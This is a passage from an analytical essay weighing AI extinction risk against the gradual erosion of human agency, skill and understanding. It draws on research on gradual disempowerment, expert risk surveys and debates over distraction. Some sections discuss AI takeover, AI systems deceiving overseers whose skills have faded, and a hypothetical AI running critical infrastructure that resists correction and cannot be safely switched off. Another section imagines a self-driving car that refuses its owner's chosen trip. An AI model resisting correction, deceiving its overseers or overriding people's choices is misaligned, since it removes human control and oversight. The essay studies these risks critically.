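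This plan seems workable, because understanding doesn't run out as open problems do. Djbinder points out that Go players could keep competing with one another after machines surpassed them, while a theorem stays proved once someone has proved it. But each generation still has to learn to understand the theorem. The difficulty is paying people to do this. Aaronson argues that people who understood the new ideas could use them to do many other things, some of them practical, but he concedes that someone might be happy to leave that to AI too. If AI applied the ideas better than people could, universities would have to fund mathematicians because human understanding is valuable in itself, as orchestras are, and would probably fund fewer mathematicians.

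### Losing influence without a takeover

Mathematics could lose most of its people and still produce theorems. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, similarly argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any AI system seizing power.

Large institutions serve people partly because people control them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need is a large part of the reason. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without human labour.

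In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Companies supply coffee because people want it and have money to buy it, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, the wages stop, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Owners of capital would still have money, and a government could share out some of the wealth, but most people could no longer put pressure on the government by withholding their work. A general strike would be a catastrophe that the government couldn't ignore if human workers produced 60% of the country's output, but it could ignore the strike if they produced 2%.

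Competition drives the change, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Skills can decline before AI takes over the work, because companies and students have less reason to invest in training for jobs they expect machines to do. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and the survey of young mathematicians seems to show an early example. In one simple model they present, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early stages could feel like a boom.

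Culture also depends on people, because ideas have always needed humans to spread them, and an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could write, select and pass on ideas among themselves, so a harmful idea might survive even if it ruined every person who believed it. People could lose influence even if human culture didn't shrink. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with some Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more art than ever and reach wider audiences but are marginal within modern states.

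States need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need helped persuade even autocrats to educate their people, and it contributed to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan two generations later. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and policed by machines would have less reason to give its citizens schools or votes.

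These losses would reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. Friendlier laws would make those companies even richer. At each turn people would have less money and their votes would matter less, so they would be less able to reverse the process.

In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer control anything. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live. Nate Soares expects an indifferent superintelligence to kill people by using the resources they need. Here a market does the same without a superintelligence, so people could become irrelevant to their own institutions before they become irrelevant to any single machine.

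### Could aligned AI keep people in charge?

One objection is that AI that did what people wanted could help them keep control. For example, every citizen might have an assistant that read new laws, spotted lobbying and argued their case. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough. Most people could still lose influence if every system did what its owner asked. A company's obedient AI would help the company replace its staff, and a dictator's would help him watch his people.

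That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that solving misalignment also solves this problem. It is weaker against the idea of AI that looks after people in general. Such a system could warn voters early and help them agree on rules that no country would adopt alone. Kulveit and colleagues would still ask who would pay for it and whether it could compete with systems built without that aim. So alignment makes gradual disempowerment easier to prevent, but only if someone uses it for that purpose.

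A second objection is that people can have influence without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. However, the officials who count the votes and the police who enforce the law are people who have elderly parents and expect pensions of their own. Nobody knows whether people would keep their voting rights if machines did those jobs.

Oil states offer a partial comparison. Several governments that live on oil money rather than taxes hold no free elections, which fits the argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades. Full automation would be a much harsher test, though, because Norway still needs Norwegians for almost everything except oil.

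Being needed is also a poor guarantee of good treatment. Slave owners held people captive because they needed their labour. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies which relied on people have committed terrible crimes, but claim that this reliance set a limit, because a system that destroyed its own people eventually collapsed. This is plausible for whole populations, but such a limit would not protect a minority that a state can do without. If machines made everything cheap, people with no economic value might even be safer from forced labour, though not from neglect.

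*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That might not happen, because a society whose people had become poor and incompetent could have trouble running chip factories. AI progress would then slow, and people would be needed again. The assumption is more likely to hold if AI can already run the factories by then.

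Given these objections, the argument can serve as a warning but not as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues identify a protection that people have always had and a technology that might remove it. They have not shown how much of people's influence depends on that protection, or how quickly the rest of that influence would fail without it.

### One decisive event or many small harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a way to fit both dangers into the study of existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, the possibility of a sudden, overwhelming event such as a superintelligence seizing power, from accumulative risk. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms that people usually class as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, thinks that an existential catastrophe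 must be decisive.

Suppose AI has filled a country's news with lies, officials have forgotten how to run the power grid without software, and most people no longer trust the courts. None of these problems would end a civilisation. But if a cyberattack then took down the grid, the country might not recover, although it could have coped with the same attack twenty years earlier. The collapse would look sudden to anyone who considered only the day of the attack, but most of its cause would be the earlier damage.

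Under this distinction, gradual harms can belong in the same category as a takeover, but only if they add up faster than people repair them. Societies often repair such harms, for instance by passing laws or going back to older methods. Bengio and colleagues considered it speculative that individual losses would build up in this way, and evidence from 2026 hasn't changed that.

A slow process can end as badly as a sudden one. Whether a world where people are alive but powerless is better than one where they are dead is a separate question of values.

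### Machines that serve people too well

Joshua Krook takes misalignment out of the story altogether. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI far more intelligent than people that acts in their best interests, and argues that they would lose control of their lives all the same. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI becomes better than people at a wide range of decisions.
2. Handing decisions over then leads to better results, so it seems foolish not to.
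3. People who rarely decide things get worse at deciding, which makes it more foolish still.
4. Banks, employers and courts begin to prefer the machine's decisions and to resist human ones.

A hypothetical example shows how the third step makes handing decisions to AI look rational. Suppose a man makes good choices about money 70% of the time, and AI does so 80% of the time. After ten years of following its advice, he makes good choices only 50% of the time on his own. The AI's advantage over him has tripled, from 10 percentage points to 30, though the AI hasn't improved. Anyone comparing the two at that point would advise him to keep using it. The comparison is correct at every moment, but it leaves out that relying on the AI widened the gap.

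Krook's example of self-driving cars supports the other side. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. Because of figures like these, some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because rain has made the roads dangerous. The car may be right about the danger, but she might reasonably think the party was worth the risk.

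Krook compares the end of this process to a conservatorship, in which a judge appoints a guardian to run the affairs of an adult who can't manage alone. He fears that AI could become the guardian of all of humanity, and that this would seem entirely justified because people's own choices really would be worse than the AI's.

Krook holds that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. If he is right, an AI that acted in people's best interests would leave them their decisions, or at least enough of them to stay in practice. The car would explain the risk and then drive to the party. His scenario therefore seems to need a slightly misaligned AI, one that tries to prevent accidents but gives no weight to freedom.

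Krook could answer that the AI wouldn't have to force anyone. People would hand over one decision after another for convenience, and an AI that respected their wishes would have to let them. That makes his case stronger but the outcome less like a conservatorship, which the person under it can't cancel at will. The comparison fits only if people have lost the skill or the legal right to take their decisions back. There is some evidence that practised skills can fade with AI use, but none yet that people lose the general ability to run their lives.

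People might also stop needing one another. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can supply affection, patience and understanding, which most people get only in limited amounts from others. A new father who used to ring his mother when the baby wouldn't sleep might ask a chatbot instead, because it answers at once, doesn't criticise, and knows more about infant sleep. He gets better advice. But even though the AI works perfectly and neither of them intends it, his mother loses a reason to be part of his week, and he may hesitate to ask her for help when he needs someone to hold the baby.

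A well-designed assistant could still suggest that a user ring his mother, and an unhappy family might welcome the distance. But competition between companies favours the assistant that people enjoy most, which may not encourage them to turn to other people. Superintelligent tools could therefore do the damage described in the erosion claim without the hostility or indifference that the extinction claim depends on.

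### Would fading skills make a takeover easier?

Cognitive harm from narrow AI could also make extinction by superintelligence more likely. If people lose the ability to judge AI's work, they may be less able to notice that a system is misaligned, or to stop it. This is still a hypothesis, because no study has tested whether people whose skills have faded are more likely to miss a dangerous act by an AI system.

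The evidence for it is indirect and comes mainly from Shen and Tamkin's programmers, who fell behind at finding errors in code, and the Polish doctors whose detection rate fell. Neither study involved a system that was hiding something, and an overseer would probably find deliberate sabotage harder to spot than an ordinary mistake.

Even a modest decline in reviewers' skill could matter if an AI system attempts several dangerous actions. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching each one. The chance of missing all of five such actions is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If fading skill cuts the catch rate to 30%, that chance rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. These figures are invented, and real failures wouldn't be independent, since a reviewer who is fooled once may be fooled in the same way again.

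There are good reasons to doubt that the link is strong. A superintelligence might outwit even the most skilled overseers, in which case it would hardly matter if they were out of practice. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, and that would apply to experts too. Most people have also never overseen an AI system, and a few hundred specialists in AI companies could keep their skills even if everyone else's declined.

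Machines can also check other machines' work. Aaronson had good grounds for believing his conjecture without understanding the proof, because Lean had verified every step. But somebody has to state correctly what the machine should check. That is fairly easy for a theorem and very hard for an instruction like "run the power grid in everyone's interest", for which nothing like Lean exists. If the overseers turn to another AI for help, they need to know that they can trust it.

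The hypothesis is most plausible for the period before superintelligence, when people can still follow much of what AI does and are relying on it to help make its successors safe. Skilled human judgement could then affect whether that work succeeds. Companies also have the most to gain from using AI to speed up research during this period, so their staff may be losing practice just when they need it.

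Dependence on AI could make a takeover easier even if the overseers missed nothing. Suppose engineers discover that a system running hospitals, payments and food deliveries has begun to resist correction. If enough people still know how to do that work by hand, they can switch the system off and put up with a few bad weeks. Otherwise, switching it off could kill people, and a government might leave it running in the hope that the problem was small. The system would not need to hide what it was doing or fight anyone, because people could no longer safely turn it off. Dennett's fear that society could fall apart within days if the internet crashed is an older version of this worry.

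## Can a loss of agency or understanding be as serious as extinction?

Losing agency or understanding could be as bad as extinction if the loss were severe, affected nearly everyone and never ended. A milder loss could still matter as much as a small chance of extinction, because far more people are likely to suffer it. Both comparisons depend on facts about AI, on what makes a life go well, and on whether it is bad if future people are never born.

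### Two meanings of "existential"

People on both sides call their danger "existential", but they mean different things by it. Nick Bostrom uses the word for threats of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nir Eisikovits, in a 2023 essay in The Conversation, uses it in a philosophical sense, to mean that AI can degrade abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human.

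A change can be existential in Eisikovits's sense but not nearly so in Bostrom's. If everyone let software choose their friends, friendship might become a different thing, but their children could go back to choosing for themselves. An asteroid, by contrast, could kill everyone without first changing what it is like to be human.

Eisikovits argues that AI is not a danger on the scale of pandemics and nuclear weapons. Covid had killed almost seven million people when he wrote, and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably killed more than 200,000. Measured in deaths, fading judgement is far less serious than either. Anyone who thinks it is as bad as extinction therefore needs a measure by which a life can lose much of its value without getting shorter, and Eisikovits doesn't offer one. He ends with T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper", although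 he expects the world to carry on.

To be existential in Bostrom's sense, a cognitive harm has to be both drastic and permanent. It would be drastic if hardly anyone could weigh evidence, notice that they were being cheated or decide what to do with their lives, but not if people only forgot how to do long division. Many small losses could perhaps add up to an existential harm if people didn't repair them in time, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk suggests.

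### What would make the loss permanent?

The best reason to expect recovery from a loss of agency or understanding is that people keep having children. A baby born in 2100 will have much the same brain as one born today, even if her parents did little thinking. The loss would therefore be permanent only if it happened again in every generation.

Societies have recovered from very large losses. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for roughly four centuries, then adapted the Phoenician alphabet. This is only partly reassuring, because the Greeks had neighbours who could still write, while AI is spreading almost everywhere at once. But a future society would have libraries, and probably AI that could teach, so people who wanted to learn a skill might be able to do so even after its last human expert had died.

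People might not want to relearn the things AI does for them. If AI is always available and always better, each new generation has as little reason to learn as the one before. It is unclear whether this would meet Bostrom's definition, since people who could relearn something and never do have arguably wasted their potential rather than lost it, though after a thousand years the difference would hardly matter.

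People might also want to recover their skills and be unable to. They might depend on AI so heavily that they couldn't stop using it long enough to practise, or whoever controlled the AI might prefer them to stay dependent. The loss of power would then make the loss of skill permanent. Narrow AI alone seems unlikely to cause this, because it leaves most tasks to people, who would still have the judgement to notice a problem and change course. A permanent cognitive loss would most plausibly come from general-purpose AI and gradual disempowerment.

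### Comparing the harms

Both dangers come with very uncertain probabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite a forecasting tournament, published in 2023, whose participants put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Nobody has a comparable figure for a drastic and permanent loss of agency. It helps to separate that possibility from the milder losses that researchers have begun to measure:

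| | Extinction by superintelligence | Mild cognitive loss | Drastic, permanent cognitive loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | Disputed, from well under 1% to very likely | High for some users and skills | Unknown |
| Scale | Everyone | Perhaps billions of people, unevenly | Most people, including those not yet born |
| Severity per person | Loss of all remaining life | Often small | Grave, though people may not notice |
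| Timing | Possibly within years | Already happening | Probably over decades |
| Reversibility | None | Probably good, though few studies have tested it | None, by definition |

People can overstate cognitive harm by combining the high probability of a mild loss with the severity of a drastic one. If a pupil learns less fraction arithmetic because she used a chatbot, that is evidence for the mild loss, but very weak evidence that humanity will stop thinking for itself.

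People who fear superintelligence can make a similar mistake by treating the chance of a takeover as the chance of extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, thinks that some people would survive in about three quarters of takeovers. A world of powerless survivors has a lot in common with the worst cognitive outcome. Someone who thinks the survivors' lives would be nearly worthless should be equally worried about people becoming powerless without a takeover.

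### Does sooner mean more important?

A harm isn't bigger because it comes first, but timing can still affect which danger deserves attention, for several reasons.

Discounting means giving a harm less weight the later it comes. Economists have good reasons to discount money, because people can invest it and will probably be richer later. Those reasons don't carry over to deaths. If we discounted deaths at 5% a year, one death today would be worse than 8 billion deaths in 500 years' time, since 1.05^500 is about 39 billion.

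Even if we accept discounting, it makes little difference here, because superintelligence may be close. Ege Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death in 2040 counts for about two thirds of a death now. If extinction were ten times as bad as the cognitive harm before discounting, it would still be more than six times as bad afterwards.

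A better reason to care about timing is that the chance to act may pass. The important date is the last one on which people can still act, which may be long before the harm. Someone who wants a pension at 70 can't wait until 69 to start saving. Extinction is the extreme case, because people can only act beforehand. If a superintelligence might arrive within a few years, urgency is a reason to work on that danger first, even though cognitive harm has already started.

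The same argument can favour work on cognitive harm. Schools still have teachers who learned to write and reason without AI, and researchers can still find people who have hardly used it. One expert in a survey by Saeri and colleagues thought people would neglect the loss of human agency over the next five years, even though that period might hold "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios". The expert expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could turn them off.

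Present harm is also easier to work on. A school can change how pupils use chatbots and see whether their exam marks improve, but nobody can test a defence on a real superintelligence. This is a good reason to spend some money on cognitive harm even if it is the smaller danger, but it doesn't make the harm worse. If someone has already given the harm a 90% probability, adding extra weight because it is so certain would count that certainty twice.

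### An example with made-up numbers

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a superintelligence kills all 8 billion people, who would otherwise have lived for another 40 years on average. The expected loss is:

0.01 × 8 billion × 40 = 3.2 billion life-years

Suppose there is also a 90% chance that AI weakens the agency or understanding of 3 billion people for 40 years, and that this lowers the quality of their lives by a fraction w. The expected loss is:

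0.9 × 3 billion × 40 × w = 108 billion × w life-years

The two are equal when w is 3.2 ÷ 108, or about 3%.

Health economists often interpret a figure like that by asking how much life a person would give up to avoid a condition. Three per cent of 40 years is about 14 months. So if the people affected would die 14 months earlier to keep their judgement, the cognitive harm is as bad as the 1% chance of extinction. Many people might accept that to keep the ability to think for themselves, but few would accept it to keep a good sense of direction.

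The answer changes a great deal with the probabilities. This table gives the loss of quality at which the two harms are equal, and the amount of life that it represents:

| Chance of extinction | Cognitive harm is 90% likely | Cognitive harm is 10% likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.3% (6 weeks) | 2.7% (13 months) |
| 1% | 3% (14 months) | 27% (11 years) |
| 10% | 30% (12 years) | Over 100% |

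A loss of more than 100% would make life worse than being dead, so extinction is the greater danger in the bottom right-hand case on any normal view of cognitive harm. Two people who agree completely about the value of agency can still reach opposite conclusions about which danger is greater if one thinks extinction is 10% likely and the other thinks it is 0.1% likely.

The 90% estimate is generous for anything more than a mild loss. No experiment has followed AI users for close to 40 years. A harm as bad as losing 14 months of life may be much less likely than 90%, and one that likely may be only as bad as losing a few days.

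The example also leaves out what people gain from AI. A driver who has lost her sense of direction but never gets lost may be better off overall. If the benefit required the loss, it makes sense to weigh one against the other. But if a better-designed satnav would have taken her home and taught her the way, the harm was avoidable and counts in full.

A deeper problem is deciding what w should measure. People may be happy with AI that thinks for them. For a report on human resilience, Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, asked experts whether people would be satisfied with AI systems. About a third expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, slightly fewer expected the opposite, and another third expected equal amounts. If w measures satisfaction, it could be zero or even negative for most people. More data about AI won't settle whether satisfaction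 is the right measure, because someone who values agency for its own sake would say that people can lose something important without missing it, like a contented prisoner who has forgotten being free.

Some philosophers also object to adding up small losses. They think no number of people losing 3% of their quality of life could outweigh others losing their lives. This view is attractive when somebody's death is certain, but it is hard to apply to small risks. Almost everyone accepts some extra risk of death to drive to a friend's house. For one of the 3 billion people in the example, a 1% chance of losing 40 years of life is an expected loss of about five months, while a 90% chance of losing 3% of the value of those years is equivalent to an expected loss of about 13 months. That person could reasonably care more about the cognitive harm, even though the totals for humanity are the same.

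### Counting future generations

Those figures cover only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later. Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree.

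Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 8 billion people alive at any time. That is 80 trillion life-years, and a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 800 billion. In the example, a cognitive harm that ends with the present generation causes a smaller loss, at most 108 billion life-years, even if it removes all the value from the lives it affects.

A permanent cognitive loss can be as serious as extinction. If there is a 90% chance that 3 billion of the 8 billion people alive at any time will have lives worse by a fraction w for the whole 10,000 years, the expected loss is 27 trillion × w. That equals the earlier figure of 800 billion when w is about 3%. The length of the future doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies both losses equally. But if the chance of permanence is 5% instead of 90%, w has to be much larger, about 53%.

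This calculation counts it as a loss when someone who would have had a good life is never born. Many people disagree, because nobody exists to suffer that loss. On their view, a 1% chance of extinction means losing only 3.2 billion expected life-years, all from people alive now. But people born into a diminished world would exist, so their worse lives may count. A permanent cognitive loss would then be as bad as the 1% chance of extinction if it lowered the quality of life by 0.012%, which is equivalent to losing less than two days in 40 years.

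Parfit's non-identity problem makes that result less secure. AI changes how people meet and when they have children, so a world with a lot of AI will soon contain different people from a world with less. The people born into the diminished world would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say that AI has made them worse off. Someone who counts only harm to particular people may therefore have to ignore most of the cognitive loss in later generations too, which would bring the figure back to about 3%.

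| Whose losses count | Cognitive loss ends with people alive now | Cognitive loss is permanent (90% likely) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only people alive now | 3% | 3% |
| Everyone, including people whom extinction would prevent from being born | No loss is large enough | 3% |
| Everyone who actually lives, but nobody who is never born | 3% | 0.012% |

The erosion claim looks strong on every view in the right-hand column only because that column is based on an assumed 90% chance of permanent loss. No study supports a probability close to that. Someone who believes the claim and cares about future generations needs evidence that the loss would be permanent more than evidence that the harm has begun.

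### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues made the most direct attempt to compare such different dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

The study covered 24 risks from AI, including misalignment (AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones), over-reliance, and the loss of human agency. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" in its definition of loss of agency. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

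They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no new measures against the risks of AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible efforts that are worth the cost. On average, the experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, falling to 9% with mitigations. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, had the highest figure, which fell from 21.5% to 12%.

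With mitigations, the expert panel gave loss of human agency and over-reliance each a 5% to 10% chance, on average, of causing a catastrophe. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five others stayed above 10%. One expert rated loss of agency at 10% under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, reasoning that cheap measures would do little about gradual disempowerment. With mitigations, the panel's average for loss of agency was within about four percentage points of its average for misalignment.

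That closeness supports the erosion claim less than it seems to, because the study defines catastrophe so broadly. More than a million deaths would count, but so would more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. A wave of AI fraud that cost more than $100 billion would be in the same category as human extinction, so the 17% for misalignment is not the probability of extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

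The scale is also poorly suited to cognitive harm. According to MIT FutureTech, it had ten areas of harm, such as deaths, property damage and loss of privacy, and experts were to use the highest level that applied in any of them. None of the ten covers lost skill, judgement or understanding. The nearest is a global breakdown of truth and trust, which appears under toxic content. An expert who thought AI would leave a generation unable to reason had to express that in terms of money, deaths or rights. Five years is also a short time for a harm that builds up slowly, though it may be too short for a superintelligence as well.

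These limits may explain why over-reliance ranked 20th out of 24 for severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may seem especially vivid, or that experts cared about something the severity scale had missed. One expert who picked over-reliance wrote that it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which makes it very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. That concern is about permanence, which the severity scale did not measure. But experts may also have picked over-reliance because, unlike an AI takeover, it was something they had already seen, such as a colleague trusting a chatbot too much.

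Experts sound more worried about cognitive harm when asked about it directly. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), 301 experts predicted how AI would affect 12 human traits. They expected mostly negative change in nine, including people's sense of agency and their willingness to think deeply about complex ideas. In the centre's 2026 report, the experts worried most about the loss of agency. These surveys show that many experts expect such losses, but the experts weren't asked whether the losses would be as bad as a million deaths.

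The Delphi percentages are averages of experts' personal beliefs, not measured frequencies. Nobody can count how often misaligned AI causes a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, because those years happen only once. A few people can also move an average a long way. If nine experts say 2% and one says 80%, the average is 9.8%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They give a margin of error of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but this covers only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The true risk could lie well outside that range.

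The average may also be too high. The experts who volunteered for the survey were probably more worried about AI risk than those who didn't, and they rated only risks in their own fields. In earlier research, specialists often gave much higher chances of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did.

Combining the figures would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap and a single disaster could count under several of them. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding them up for this reason. For example, an AI system that deceived overseers who had come to trust it too much could count as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and over-reliance. Eighteen of the risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, but the overlap means we can't treat them as independent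 and calculate the chance of at least one as 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%.

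## Why do informed people rank the two dangers differently, and must the two compete?

Experts disagree sharply about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and averaging their estimates doesn't explain why. More evidence could bring them closer together if they expect different things to happen, but it may do little if they value different things. People who put one danger first also often accuse the other side of distracting from it. Researchers have now studied both the disagreement and the accusation.

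### What the disagreement is about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme that has hosted many AI researchers. The study used language models to extract what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI and break it down into 1,943 conclusions and their supporting premises.

The study sorts premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. For example, a guest who wants to ban superintelligence might start from the fact that developers can't reliably align today's models, and the forecast that somebody will build a superintelligence by 2035. She might add the causal claim that a misaligned superintelligence would kill anyone who could switch it off. She also relies on a definition of superintelligence, and on the value judgement that survival matters more than faster medical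 progress. Guests often leave a premise unsaid, especially a value judgement, so the study also used the models to infer what each speaker must have assumed for the argument to follow.

Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by somebody else, and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. They separated root disagreements from those that follow from them. For example, two people who disagree about how suddenly AI will improve may also disagree about whether safety rules can keep up. If agreeing on the first question would settle the second, only the first disagreement is a root.

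On existential risk, 40% of root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts and only 11% about values. Another 19% were about present facts, roughly half the share the researchers would have expected from how often guests cited facts. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they expect AI to develop differently. LeCun expects gradual improvement, which would give people time to develop countermeasures. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, expects that systems will keep modifying themselves and that people won't get a second chance after a fatal mistake.

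Arguments about AI and human relationships looked somewhat different. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, said on the podcast that chatbots can reduce loneliness. In another episode, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that but said contact with real people is preferable. Value judgements made up a third of disagreements on this topic but a quarter of the premises, and definitions also caused more disagreement than expected. Neither difference was statistically significant, because the comparison used only 65 conclusions. Causal claims were still the largest source of root disagreements, at 42%.

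These results come from one podcast, whose guests mostly discuss science and technology, and language models did nearly all the sorting. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check can't show whether the models correctly identified the root disagreements. The result on existential risk is more convincing because an earlier project, in which opposing experts discussed AI risk for months, also found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts. The result on relationships is weak evidence about the erosion claim, because people who prefer a chatbot to their friends may still think for themselves.

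Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists and pessimists about the same danger, which is a different question from which danger is worse. Two people could agree exactly on how likely extinction is and how much judgement people will lose, and still rank the dangers differently because one of them values agency for its own sake. So values may matter much more to the ranking than to the argument over extinction, and better evidence could settle much of that argument without settling the ranking.

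### Does fear of extinction distract from present harm?

Daniel Dennett charged in Edge that alarm about the singularity distracts people from a nearer danger, but he gave no evidence. Richards and colleagues, writing in Noema, offered limited attention as a reason to believe it. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Making extinction a global priority would therefore take attention and money from problems such as surveillance, cybersecurity and biased decisions.

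People were still making the charge in September 2026, when Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* complained that a fixation on hypothetical superintelligence was making people forget the harm AI already does, including "cognitive surrender" among students.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on 10,800 people in three online experiments. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks from AI. This table shows how reading the existential headlines changed people's average ratings:

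| What people rated | February 2024: 3,000 Americans | May 2024: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | June 2024: 4,800 Americans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
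| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, though the effect was less clear on a ten-point version of the question. The headlines didn't consistently make people less worried about immediate harm. The only result that supports the charge is the 0.42-point fall in the impact people expected immediate harms to have. That result narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and the larger experiment that followed found no such fall.

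This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people care less about everything else. But reading five headlines is much less exposure than following the news for three years. The immediate harms that worried people most were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, so we can't tell from the experiments whether fear of extinction crowds out concern about lost skill or judgement.

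The experiments measured public opinion, but Richards and colleagues were also worried about governments, funders and researchers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Ministers could be equally worried about both dangers but have only one team of AI specialists. If that team spends the year testing models for signs of deception, it can't also study how chatbots affect pupils.

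Another version of the charge is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which distract from present harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which made people more afraid. The paper accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if it was very abstract, concerned only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly played down current harms.

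American politics in 2026 shows that institutions can act on both dangers at once. In September, two members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the country's two largest school districts restricted pupils' use of AI. These efforts didn't compete for the same budget, because Congress doesn't run those schools. Work on one danger could still distract from the other elsewhere, for example in a research agency that has to choose between grant applications.

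Extinction warnings may also hold people's attention less than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners against superintelligence have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms too.

### Does present harm distract from extinction?

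People who fear superintelligence make the opposite accusation, that focusing on present harm delays preparation for a danger that allows no second try. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

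His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, but its engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100. After the accident, NASA could redesign the seals and fly again. Nobody could correct the mistake after extinction, so people who wait for clear proof of the danger may get it too late to act.

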